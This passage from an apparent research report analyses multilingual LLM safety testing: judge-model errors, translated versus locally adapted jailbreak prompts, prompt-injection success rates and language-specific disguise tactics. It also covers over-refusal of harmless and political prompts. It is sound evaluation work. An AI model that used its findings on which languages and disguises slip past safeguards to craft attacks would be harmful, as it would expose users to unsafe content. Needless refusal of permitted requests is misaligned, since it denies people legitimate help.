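In Zulu, GPT-4o gave half as many unsafe answers as Claude Opus 4.5 (4 versus 8), but it also recovered far fewer of the requests (53 versus 97). If all the unsafe answers were to recovered requests, the two models answered nearly the same share of those requests unsafely, 7.5% for GPT-4o and 8.2% for Opus. In Yoruba, the models have similar overall rates of unsafe answers, but the same calculation gives 30% for GPT-4o and 11% for Opus.

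These conditional rates are rough. The requests that a model recovers may be easier to recognize as harmful than the ones it doesn't, and a model may understand a request but refuse too curtly to show it. Jiang and colleagues also used different rules for generic refusals in English and in the low-resource languages, which could explain part of the drop in recovery. They measured agreement between independent human readers only on prompts in Toki Pona, a constructed language, and not in Zulu or Yoruba.

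The joint testing exercise produced similar cases. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the prompt. In French, a model that had been instructed not to discuss space travel received a disguised question about the moon landing. It was counted as following its instructions because it decoded the question incorrectly.

### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers in some language and 200 of them are unsafe, a true rate of 20%. The judge correctly flags 60% of the unsafe answers (120) and wrongly flags 2% of the 800 safe ones (16). The measured rate is therefore 136 out of 1,000, or 13.6%, which is nearly a third lower than the true rate.

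A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the earlier formula for the true rate. With *m* as the measured rate, *s* as the share of unsafe answers caught and *f* as the share of safe answers wrongly flagged, it is

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

which here gives (0.136 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.20.

The same judge would overstate the risk for a very safe model. If 10 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, it would catch 6 of them but also flag about 20 of the 990 safe ones, and so report a rate of 2.6% instead of 1%. The two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 4.8%. The judge overstates risk below that rate and understates it above, so models look more alike than they are. The measured gap between two languages also shrinks, to *s* − *f*, or 58%, of the true gap if *s* and *f* are the same in both. If the judge is weaker in one language, the measured gap can disappear or change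 direction.

In the joint testing exercise, for example, the Japanese team compared the judge's labels with their own on 400 prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |
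| Rate reported by the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge caught 51% of the unacceptable answers from Model 1 and 37% of those from Model 2. Relying on its labels would have halved the first model's reported rate and cut the second's by nearly two thirds. Correcting Model 2's rate with Model 1's catch rate would give 5.4% instead of 7.5%. The two catch rates could differ by chance, but checking a judge on one model may not be enough to correct its labels for another.

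The annotators could see which model had written each answer and how the judge had labelled it. This may have biased their labels towards the judge's, in which case the judge's true error rates are higher. It might also explain why they never overruled the judge when it labelled an answer unacceptable.

Poor Japanese can't explain all the misses either, since 62% of the outputs on these prompts were in English. Across languages, disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. In Telugu, it approved a step-by-step answer to a harmful request because the answer ended with a short section on ethics. Vij and colleagues found the same weakness in English.

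The judge also missed many refusals. For Model 1, people counted 152 acceptable refusals among the 400 Japanese answers, while the judge counted 67. In Farsi, it missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. Refusals in Farsi, French, Korean and Japanese were often indirect, which the participants attributed to politeness. A test that counts every answer except a refusal as a failure would therefore overstate the risk in these languages, although the same judge understates the risk when it counts unsafe answers.

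### Agreement between people and model judges

People and the judge disagreed most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, Mandarin at 10.6%, Farsi at 8.9%, French at 8.3% and Korean at 6.7%. The other four languages in the exercise, including English, Cantonese and Swahili, were at 5% or below.

Resource level doesn't explain this order, because Japanese has far more text than Swahili. Differences between the prompt sets explain part of it. Prompt injection caused the most disagreement in every non-English set that included it, and the Cantonese and Farsi sets left it out. The figures also seem to mix different kinds of disagreement. The French team reports that people and the judge agreed in 97% of cases on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed about refusals in 8% of the answers on two of the three prompt collections.

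The four reviewers for Korean also often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Most other languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and Telugu and Farsi had only one reviewer each. The human labels are therefore an imperfect standard for measuring the judge.

A check from October 2026 found errors in the opposite direction. For *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent four models harmful requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. Two people labelled 185 of the answers without seeing the automatic labels or the models' names. The two model judges' labels matched the final human labels for 182 and 183 answers on refusal, but for only 178 and 177 on unsafe content.

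The published agreement statistics imply that people found 15 unsafe answers (8%), while the two model judges found 20 and 21 (about 11%). Both judges overstated the risk because each missed only one unsafe answer but wrongly flagged six or seven safe ones. The judge in the Japanese exercise understated the risk, so we can't assume which way a model judge errs without checking it.

In an earlier pilot by Zhou and colleagues, replacing one judge with the other raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%. Comparisons within the pilot changed much less. Translating the harmful part of a request raised the rate by 11.5 percentage points with the first judge and 9.9 with the second. The judges seem to have differed mainly in how much detail they required to call an answer unsafe, which affects every condition in a similar way.

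When Zhang and colleagues switched the judge from GPT-5.2 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Their three model judges disagreed more often about Javanese answers (16.0%) than English ones (9.5%), but less often about Korean ones (7.6%). The judges also disagreed more often about the requests with the highest *τ* than about the rest (17.7% against 9.8%), so some of the apparent gap between languages could be uncertainty about the labels.

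### Translating back into English

Testers who don't speak a language often translate text back into English, either to check the prompts or to judge the answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared each original English prompt with its back-translation letter by letter, scoring identical text as 1. The harmful parts of the requests averaged 0.76 after a round trip through Chinese and 0.88 through Spanish. But this score measures spelling, not meaning. By the same method, "copy this handwriting" scores 0.84 against "forge this handwriting", above the Chinese average, even though the harmful intent is gone. An accurate paraphrase could score much lower. Back-translation is useful for finding garbled prompts, but it can easily miss softened ones.

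The direction of the error is harder to predict when answers are translated. A translation that drops a dangerous detail lowers the reported rate of harmful answers, while one that turns a barely readable answer into fluent English can raise it, because the judge sees clearer instructions than the user did.

Zhang and colleagues had human evaluators check GPT-5.2's labels. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other languages they couldn't read. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali.

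Agreement was perfect in three languages that people read through Google Translate, and lower in two where native speakers were available. With only 30 answers per language, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that the translation dropped unsafe details that the judge also missed, but that a native speaker would have noticed. Labelling the same answers twice, once in the original language and once in English, would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so.

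### From labels to a single rate

Even with accurate labels, the average failure rate depends on which prompts and answers are included. Japan reports that prompt injection succeeded in 63.7% of attempts on Model 1 in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. The Japanese failure rate is about 37% when the 251 injection prompts are combined with the 400 from MLCommons, but 20% on the MLCommons prompts alone. Leaving out the injection prompts, as the Cantonese and Farsi translators did, would by itself make a language look much safer.

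Harmless prompts in a safety test lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. After native speakers pointed out a MultiJail request about how to protect a credit card from criminals, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate all 315 English requests. It classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless. If a model never gives an unsafe answer to those 45, a reported rate of 10% means a rate of 11.7% on the other 270. This affects all languages about equally, so it matters more for estimating the size of the risk than for comparing languages.

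Testers also have to decide how to count unusable answers. Suppose a model gives 20 unsafe answers, 140 refusals and 40 incoherent replies. The unsafe rate is 10% if the incoherent replies count as safe and 12.5% if the tester drops them. Zhang and colleagues dropped unusable answers, but these made up less than 1% of the data. In languages that a model handles poorly, the choice could matter a great deal.

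Errors at different steps can also cancel out. In the earlier invented example, one faulty translation in 20 raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8.3% to 10.9%. If a judge then catches 60% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the reported rate is 8.3%, the same as the true rate with correct translations. Only someone who read the translations and the answers would discover that both the translator and the judge had made mistakes.

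## Translated prompts compared with locally grounded ones

An accurately translated safety test can still have American content. A request for an article disparaging a minority in New York is still about New York when translated into Japanese, although someone trying to stir up hatred in Japan would name a group that lives in Japan. The laws, institutions and slang behind the English requests carry over too. An English test is also unlikely to cover some local forms of harm, such as the rental fraud and regional tensions in South Korea that *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) mentions.

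A model could refuse either translated or locally grounded prompts more often. A model that learned to refuse English insults may not refuse a local one. But it may be more likely to refuse a prompt that names a real extremist group than one that describes a group generically, and if it has no information about a local institution, its answer may be too vague to be harmful.

Critics of translated tests say that the tests underestimate the rate of unsafe answers and that they miss particular failures. These two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a tester writes 100 harmful scenarios, each in a translated and a local version, and tries both versions on two models.

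| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer to both versions | 12 | 12 |
| Unsafe answer to the translated version only | 3 | 8 |
| Unsafe answer to the local version only | 9 | 5 |
| Rate with translated prompts | 15% | 20% |
| Rate with local prompts | 21% | 17% |

The translated test underestimates model A's rate of unsafe answers. For model B, it gives a higher rate than the local test but still misses 5 of the 17 scenarios in which the local test gets an unsafe answer.

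### The same requests, translated and adapted

Choi, Lim and Kim took English requests from at least six published safety collections and kept those that six leading models all assigned to the same one of twelve harm categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then produced two versions of each request in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. One was a direct translation. They made the other as follows:

1. A model reduced the English request to a skeleton, with labelled slots for details such as the target, place and method.
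2. Experts on each language and culture collected news articles, legal information and cases from online communities.
3. Gemini filled the slots with this material, and the experts checked that the result sounded natural and kept the original intent.

This gave 500 pairs per language. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered them, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

| Language | Translated | Adapted | Difference (points) | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
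|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 | +2.8 (Llama) | +14.8 (Gemma) |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 | +5.2 (Qwen) | +11.0 (EXAONE) |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 | +9.1 (Qwen) | +18.2 (Gemma) |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 | +2.6 (EXAONE) | +18.6 (Gemma) |

Adapted prompts drew more unsafe answers than translated ones in all 16 combinations of language and model, with an average rate of 45.0% against 35.7%. Gemma-3-12B had the lowest rate in every language on translated prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B had a lower rate than Gemma on adapted prompts in Korean and Thai.

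Choi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 500 prompts in each version, the two smallest differences could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain 16 differences in the same direction.

The results by category are less reliable because each combination of category and language has only about 42 pairs of prompts. The adapted rate was higher in 44 of the 48 combinations, but the increase for violence and extremism in Korean was 0.6 points, or about one answer across all four models. Some of the larger differences vary widely between languages. Adaptation raised the rate for illegal activities by 21.3 points in Korean but lowered it by 9.2 in Khmer, and it raised the rate for misinformation by 20.3 points in Thai but lowered it by 15.5 in Korean.

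### What else the adaptation changed

Choi and colleagues' quality scores suggest that the two versions of each prompt differ in more than cultural context, although the researchers argue that any difference must come from that context because the versions share a seed. GPT-4.1 rated every prompt for cultural depth (0 to 3), plausibility (0 to 5) and adherence (0 to 5), which measures how many of the details expected for its harm category the prompt contains. Average cultural depth rose from 0.17 to 1.9, as intended. But in Japanese, plausibility also rose from 2.84 to 4.37 and adherence from 3.24 to 4.61.

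The translated Japanese prompts had especially low adherence scores in two categories, 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, compared with 4.25 and 4.83 for the adapted prompts. Many of the translated prompts in these categories apparently did not clearly ask for the harm they were supposed to test. The same two categories have the largest Japanese differences, at 14.1 and 20.0 points. Without them, the average difference would be 6.1 points instead of 7.9.

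Higher adherence may raise the rate of unsafe answers. A prompt that specifies a target and a method calls for a more specific answer, which a judge can more easily recognize as harmful. A translated prompt with the same amount of detail might have had the same effect.

Adherence can't explain all of the difference in unsafe answers, because it rose by only 0.13 in Thai, where that difference was largest. Cultural depth doesn't account for the order of the languages either. Khmer prompts gained the most depth and Thai prompts the least, yet the rate of unsafe answers rose more in Thai. Three of the four models already gave unsafe answers to about 60% or more of the translated Khmer prompts, which left less room for an increase.

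The agreement between the 16 combinations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them used the same generator and judge. If Gemini wrote more pointed prompts when it had a local news story to work from, every model would seem less safe on the adapted set. The same would happen if GPT-4.1 judged answers more strictly when they named a real institution. Native speakers could check for this by rating the severity and explicitness of both versions of each prompt without knowing which was which. Testers could then compare only the pairs with equal ratings.

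### Replacing generic terms with local ones

Neuwinger and colleagues came closer to isolating local content in MSafeTemp, the collection they also used for training. Both versions of a request start from the same translated template. In the generic version, a model fills the slots with terms that could appear in any country. In the localized version, the model fills them with a local group, organization, event or institution from a "cultural card", which it wrote for that language and a second model checked. The first model may also reword the sentence to fit. In a small study covering 11 languages, native or fluent speakers rated the cultural fit of the prompts at 4.46 out of 5 on average.

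The table shows attack success rates on the HarmBench requests, averaged over the 58 languages that have both versions. The last column gives the change from generic to localized prompts on the WildGuard requests in 43 languages.

| Model | English original | Generic terms | Local terms | Languages with a higher local rate | Change on WildGuard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 7 | −0.1 |
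| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 13 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 10 | −1.9 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 20 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 3 | −1.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.4% | 39 | −1.9 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.1% | 5.9% | 4 | −5.0 |

Localized prompts were clearly less successful than translated ones against five of the seven models on HarmBench and six on WildGuard. Apertus-8B was less safe with localized prompts on HarmBench but safer with them on WildGuard, so the effect depends on the requests as well as the model.

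Most of these models are larger and newer than the four that Choi and colleagues tested, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. Its rate rose with adapted prompts in all four of Choi and colleagues' languages, by 2.8 to 10.8 points, but fell by an average of 2.7 points in MSafeTemp. The choice of languages doesn't explain it either. Averaged over eight models on the WildGuard requests, the Korean rate was 7.3% with both kinds of prompt, and the Thai rate fell from 6.0% to 4.3%.

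The difference in baseline prompts may matter more. Choi and colleagues compared adapted prompts with translations that were often less detailed and less plausible. In MSafeTemp, the generic prompts already have suitable details in every slot, so localization adds little except the local reference. If much of the increase that Choi and colleagues found came from better-specified prompts, that part should be absent in MSafeTemp.

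But the fall in MSafeTemp may also be misleading. A judge model found suitable local terms for only about 27% of the HarmBench templates. The generic averages in the comparison are almost identical to those for all the translated prompts, including the ones with no localized counterpart, so the two columns seem to cover different mixtures of requests. A request for malicious code, for example, may have no natural place for a local group or event. If models are more likely to refuse the kinds of request that can be localized, the rate would fall even if the local terms had no effect.

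A smaller experiment, with two models and twelve languages, avoids this problem by using only combinations of request and language that appear in every version. Neuwinger and colleagues added a version in which the generator inserted the local term and otherwise changed only the grammar.

| Version | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local terms, sentence reworded | 13.9% | 14.4% |
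| Local terms, sentence unchanged | 13.1% | 13.3% |

Olmo's rate no longer falls when the sentence is reworded around the local term, and the versions differ by at most three points. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local terms do not change how often a model fails. The results are consistent with this, although an effect of two or three points would be hard to detect with 511 and 644 combinations.

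The severity labels remain a weak point here too. Each localized prompt keeps the harm label of its English original, but Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local slur or extremist group can make a request more serious. They have not yet relabelled a sample to find out how often this happens.

### Korean language and Korean setting

Neither study can separate the effects of language and setting, because neither includes English prompts about, say, Korean institutions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) does include them. Researchers at Scale AI, an American data company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute produced 1,235 adversarial requests about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. They made four versions of each of the 670 requests that depend on a particular country, combining English or Korean with an American or Korean setting.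 Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and substituted comparable Korean agencies, places and people. The researchers barred contributors from using AI tools to write the prompts.

The benchmark scores severity as well as success. Each request has a list of up to seven harmful details, weighted from 1 to 3, and three models check which details appear in the answer. A refusal scores 0. In a hypothetical request with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer containing only the first detail scores 3/6, or 50.

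| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| American setting | 40 | 28 |
| Korean setting | 34 | 27 |

Switching from English to Korean lowers the score by 12 points in the American setting but by only 7 in the Korean one. Switching from the American setting to the Korean one lowers it by 6 points in English and 1 in Korean, an average of 3.5. An ordinary translated test would give a score of 28, compared with 27 for fully Korean prompts.

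Across 14 models, switching the prompts to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Eleven of the models scored lower on Korean prompts with a Korean setting than on Korean prompts with an American one. A translated test keeps the American setting, so it would have overstated the harm for those 11 models.

Lower scores in Korean don't necessarily mean that the models were better at recognizing harm, because they also refused harmless requests more often, in some cases about twice as often as in English. But refusals account for only part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues looked only at answers that weren't refusals, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

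Another possible explanation is that translation or a change of names may have made some jailbreak tactics less effective because they depended on the exact English. Many of the prompts use tactics such as role play or disguised wording, which the red-teamers had refined repeatedly against leading American models. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the tactics and left short, direct requests. The average effect of language on compliance was then only 0.9 points, but the models differed in direction. Five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, while five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

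For the open models, the apparent safety of Korean seems to come from jailbreaks that no longer worked. The reversal suggests that the effect of localization could depend on whether the test uses plain requests or carefully tuned attacks. It doesn't confirm Choi and colleagues' result, because it concerns the Korean language and not the Korean setting.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models gave more unsafe answers with local content on two other Korean benchmarks, CAGE and KSAFE-MM. CAGE introduced the method that Choi and colleagues later extended to other languages, so its result and theirs are not independent. KSAFE-MM includes images and new requests about sensitive episodes in Korean history and society. The results may differ from those of ROK-FORTRESS because the benchmarks define localization differently. ROK-FORTRESS replaces American names with Korean ones but keeps the harmful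 aim, so its adapted requests can't reveal harms that have no American counterpart.

### Prompts that start in the language

To find such harms, a tester has to start with local material. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, including Chinese and Korean but not Japanese. Some prompts are translated from English, some are translated and adapted to the local culture, and some come from text originally written in the language. Ning, Gu and colleagues gathered this native material by searching forums and social media with the help of native speakers, and by consulting local laws on topics such as crime.

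For the adapted prompts, one model translates the English, a second step estimates whether the result is accurate and culturally suitable, and a third revises it if necessary. Human annotators then review it. In samples of 500 prompts, this process reduced the error rate, which counts cultural mismatches as well as ordinary mistakes, from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. The starting rates suggest that collections relying on a model's first translation may contain many errors.

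Native material has its own problems. Ning and colleagues filtered it with two safety models, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, to keep only harmful content. If neither model recognized a local slur as harmful, the filter would probably discard it, even though translated tests lack such examples. What people post on a forum may also differ from what they ask a chatbot to do.

LinguaSafe's main results combine prompts from all three sources, so they don't show whether native prompts produce more unsafe answers than translated ones. The prompts also differ between languages, so a higher score in one language may only mean that its prompts are harder. Ning and colleagues write that most models do significantly better in English. But English had the best score for only four of the nine models on their overall measure, which combines recognizing harmful content with answering safely.

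Jain and colleagues (2024) found that models produced much more toxicity when prompted with native text than with translated text. This supports using native material in toxicity tests, but it is weaker evidence about refusal.

### Failures that only one version reaches

The best evidence on missed failures comes from MSafeTemp's two-model experiment. Neuwinger and colleagues compared equal numbers of generic and localized prompts, using the version of the localized prompts that inserted a local term and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Of the requests that produced a failure in at least one set, only 45% did so in both sets for one model and 40% for the other. Among the failures that appeared in just one set, about 45% appeared only with local terms.

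Suppose 100 requests caused a failure in at least one prompt set, with an overlap of 45%. Of these, 45 did so in both sets, about 30 only in the generic set, and about 25 only in the localized set. Testing with the generic prompts alone would therefore have missed about 25 of the 70 failures found with the localized prompts, or 36%.

Neuwinger and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that translation alone cannot expose these failures. If two sets of prompts expose failures on equally many requests, each will always account for half of the failures that only one set finds. We would therefore expect a figure close to 45% from any two sets of similar strength, whether or not one is localized. The overlap between the sets is more informative, but two generic sets would also expose somewhat different failures. For Apertus-70B on the WildGuard requests, testing one generic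 wording per template exposed failures in 14.4% of templates, while testing up to five exposed failures in 25.8%. To show that local terms matter, researchers would need to find that two generic sets overlap more than a generic set and a localized set do.

The claim that translated tests miss particular failures has better support than the claim that they understate failure rates. It requires only that models fail on the local version of some requests but not on the translated one. MSafeTemp found such cases even where the overall rates were nearly equal, though it is unclear how many of them depend on the local content. The claim about rates depends mainly on Choi and colleagues' prompts, which also differ from the translations in detail and plausibility. The other two paired comparisons found little change or a fall in the failure rate.

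How much a translated test undercounts unsafe answers in real use depends on the share of harmful requests that have local content, as well as on the gap between translated and local prompts. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 15% of harmful requests without local content and 25% of those with it. If a fifth of the harmful requests that people send have local content, the overall rate is 17%, close to the 15% that a translated test would report. If four fifths do, the overall rate is 23%. Calculating the undercount would require a sample of real requests in each language, which none of these collections provides.

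## Chinese and Japanese

English tests understate the risk in Chinese and Japanese for some models but not for others. Neuwinger and colleagues report attack success rates for both languages on their translated WildGuard and HarmBench requests. The English rates below are for prompts they reworded in the same way as the translations, so these rates differ from those for the original English requests.

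| Model | WildGuard: English | WildGuard: Chinese | WildGuard: Japanese | HarmBench: English | HarmBench: Chinese | HarmBench: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 4.3% | 15.5% | 16.7% | 5.3% | 9.8% | 14.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.3% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 4.1% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.6% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
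| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 14.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% | <1% | <1% | <1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% | <1% | <1% | <1% |

On the WildGuard requests, testing only in English would have understated the Chinese rate for four of the eight models by 3 to 11 points. Gemma's Chinese rate was more than four times its English rate, while Llama's two rates were nearly equal. Five models had rates 2 to 12 points higher in Japanese than in English.

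The gap also depends on the request set. On HarmBench, Gemma was about as safe in Chinese as in English and much safer in Japanese, while Llama was safer in Chinese than in English but less safe in Japanese. Only Olmo and the two older Apertus models had higher rates in both languages than in English on both sets. Each rate comes from thousands of prompts, but these were all made from 500 WildGuard or 200 HarmBench requests, so a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. Gemma also wrote and translated the prompts, which may make its results atypical.

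A test with only one wording of each request could find a clear gap between Chinese and English in either direction, depending on the wording. Each request had one main wording and two paraphrases. On the WildGuard requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers was 5.1 points lower for the Chinese paraphrases than for the main Chinese wording, but 3.6 points higher for the English paraphrases than for the main English wording. If the paraphrases make up two thirds of the prompts, the rates would be about 15.6% in Chinese and 9.5% in English for the main wordings, and about 10.5% in Chinese and 13.1% in English for the paraphrases.

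Some of the models with large gaps refuse less often in Chinese and Japanese even when the prompt is harmless. On harmless prompts derived from WildGuard, Gemma refused 13.0% in English, 3.9% in Chinese and 6.2% in Japanese. For Apertus-70B, the rates were 41.4%, 4.1% and 3.7%. Part of the gap in unsafe answers therefore seems to come from a weaker general tendency to refuse, not just from a failure to recognize harmful requests.

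Spanish and German help test the role of distance, since both are closer to English and have plenty of training text. Averaged over the eight models, the WildGuard rate was 5.6% in Spanish, 5.7% in German, 7.4% in Chinese and 7.7% in Japanese. The higher rates in Chinese and Japanese are consistent with an effect of distance, but most of the difference comes from Llama, whose rate was 2.2% in Spanish and 14.1% in Japanese. Without Llama, all four averages lie between 5.8% and 6.8%.

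On HarmBench, Japanese does stand out. Excluding Llama, the average is about 5% in Japanese, 4% in Chinese and 3% in Spanish and German. Japanese word order could explain the higher Japanese figure, but so could a shortage of Japanese safety examples.

### Chinese tests with local content

Neuwinger and colleagues' localized prompts provide little evidence that translated tests understate the rate of unsafe answers in Chinese. When they put Chinese groups, events and institutions into the WildGuard requests, the rate fell for six of the eight models, including from 12.2% to 6.8% for Llama and from 15.5% to 9.9% for Apertus-70B. It stayed at 0.2% for Qwen and rose only for Olmo, from 7.5% to 9.0%. However, they could localize only some of the requests, and those may be easier to refuse. Only one Chinese speaker checked a sample of the prompts, and that person agreed with the safety labels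 of 31 out of 40 and rated the cultural fit of nine.

These prompts also start from English requests. In 2024, Yuxia Wang and colleagues published a Chinese extension of Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of risky questions. The extension has 3,042 questions of three kinds: direct harmful questions, indirect versions that look innocent but aim at the same harm, and harmless questions that look risky. Testers can therefore measure unsafe answers and over-refusal on the same topics. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) adapted the extension for use in Kazakhstan.

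The adaptation also gives a rough idea of how much of the Chinese set is specific to China. Goloburda and colleagues replaced names and institutions and turned questions about Chinese dynasties into questions about Kazakh history. This produced 2,724 adapted questions in each of Kazakh and Russian, covering five general areas of risk. About nine tenths of the Chinese questions therefore seem to have carried over, so most of the harms they cover are probably not specific to China, although the details are.

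*Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) starts from Chinese internet usage instead. A native speaker wrote all 1,897 prompts in its dataset, ChiSafe-PAS, by hand. For each labelled prompt, the correct response is to refuse, answer normally, or redirect, which means acknowledging the message and pointing to support or context without adopting any harmful framing.

| Topic | Prompts | Labelled | Refuse | Redirect | Answer |
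|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and violence | 500 | 147 | 40 | 31 | 76 |
| Drugs and illicit trade | 501 | 501 | 501 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 499 | 499 | 303 | 159 | 37 |
| Satire | 397 | 397 | 0 | 397 | 0 |
| Total | 1,897 | 1,544 | 844 | 587 | 113 |

The three labels are more informative than a division into safe and unsafe, particularly for prompts from people in distress, who need neither a refusal nor instructions. But the labels are unevenly distributed, which makes scores harder to interpret. A model that refused every prompt would be right 55% of the time overall and 100% of the time on prompts about drugs. Only 113 prompts test whether a model answers harmless questions normally.

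ChiSafe-PAS mainly adds ways of disguising a request. Some of these depend on the Chinese writing system, so they would not appear in a translation of an English prompt. Zaghouani and colleagues classified 480 of the self-harm and violence prompts by type of disguise. Of these, 269 (56%) had little disguise or used a kind that could occur in any language, such as presenting the request as curiosity. About 11% relied on substitutions specific to the writing system and 10% on slang. The rest combined several methods or did not fit the other categories.

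Zaghouani and colleagues state that safety systems that work well in English break down in Chinese. They didn't test any models, so ChiSafe-PAS doesn't yet provide evidence for this. A future test would also need disguised English prompts, or Chinese prompts with and without the disguise. Otherwise, a model that failed on disguised Chinese might have failed because of the disguise rather than the language.

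The labels need more checking too. An undergraduate native speaker wrote the prompts and made the first set of labels. A more experienced annotator then reviewed each label instead of labelling the prompts independently, so the researchers couldn't measure agreement between annotators. One person's prompts are unlikely to cover the usage of every region, generation and platform.

### Models developed in China and political refusals

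Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba, is the only model from a Chinese developer in the table of WildGuard and HarmBench results. Its attack success rate was very low in Chinese and equally low in English and Japanese. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did about as well. A model therefore doesn't need a Chinese developer to have a low rate in Chinese, and Chinese developers' easier access to Chinese safety examples and Chinese-speaking annotators doesn't obviously explain Qwen's low rate.

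The over-refusal results are also inconclusive. Qwen refused harmless prompts derived from HarmBench more often in Chinese (8.8%) than in any of the other 59 languages, but it refused those derived from WildGuard less often in Chinese (12.1%) than in any of the other 43. Some of the supposedly harmless prompts may deserve a refusal, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

Other comparisons are no clearer. In the item response study by Zhang and colleagues, which included Chinese, all four DeepSeek configurations were least safe in English, but so were all 16 configurations of Grok, an American model. Locally developed models also had mixed results in Russian and Kazakh. Goloburda and colleagues found that the Russian model YandexGPT gave the highest share of safe answers in Russian (93.6%, against 93.5% for Claude). But KazLLM-1.0-8B, a model built for Kazakh, gave a smaller share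 of safe answers in Kazakh than Llama-3.1-8B (74.8% against 85.9%).

Refusals on political topics complicate the comparison further. A model may refuse to discuss a government because its developer follows local content rules, yet readily help with fraud. Some Chinese safety tests count refusing either kind of request as safe. *ChineseSafe* (2024) contains 205,034 examples chosen to match China's rules for moderating internet content, and political sensitivity is one of its ten categories. Its example for that category is an inference question, like those in the transfer experiments described earlier, about whether continuing misconduct among officials implies that corruption is hard to eradicate. Answering it would not give anyone the means to do harm.

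Suppose a test contains 100 harmful requests and 100 political questions, and counts any substantive answer as unsafe. Model A answers 15 harmful requests and 5 political questions, while Model B answers 5 harmful requests and 70 political questions. The unsafe rate is then 10% for A and 37.5% for B, although B answered only a third as many harmful requests. A tester who considered the political questions harmless would instead report over-refusal rates of 95% for A and 30% for B on those questions.

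Satire raises the same problem in ChiSafe-PAS. Zaghouani and colleagues don't consider satire harmful, and they included it partly to detect over-refusal. But the dataset treats redirection as the correct response to all 397 satire prompts. One prompt asks for a fable about recent political events without real names, and a model that wrote a harmless fable would be marked wrong. To compare Chinese and other developers, testers should report political questions separately from requests for help with crime, violence or fraud, and test every model on both sets in Chinese and English.

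### Japanese questions written in Japan

Choi, Lim and Kim found that translated Japanese prompts drew unsafe answers 7.9 points less often on average than local ones, though the local prompts were also more detailed and plausible. Neuwinger and colleagues found that localizing WildGuard prompts changed the rate of unsafe answers in Japanese by less than one point for five of the eight models. The rate rose from 12.9% to 16.1% for Olmo but fell from 16.7% to 12.2% for Apertus-70B and from 4.4% to 1.4% for Gemma. Their human study had no Japanese reader, so nobody has confirmed that these prompts sound natural or fit their setting.

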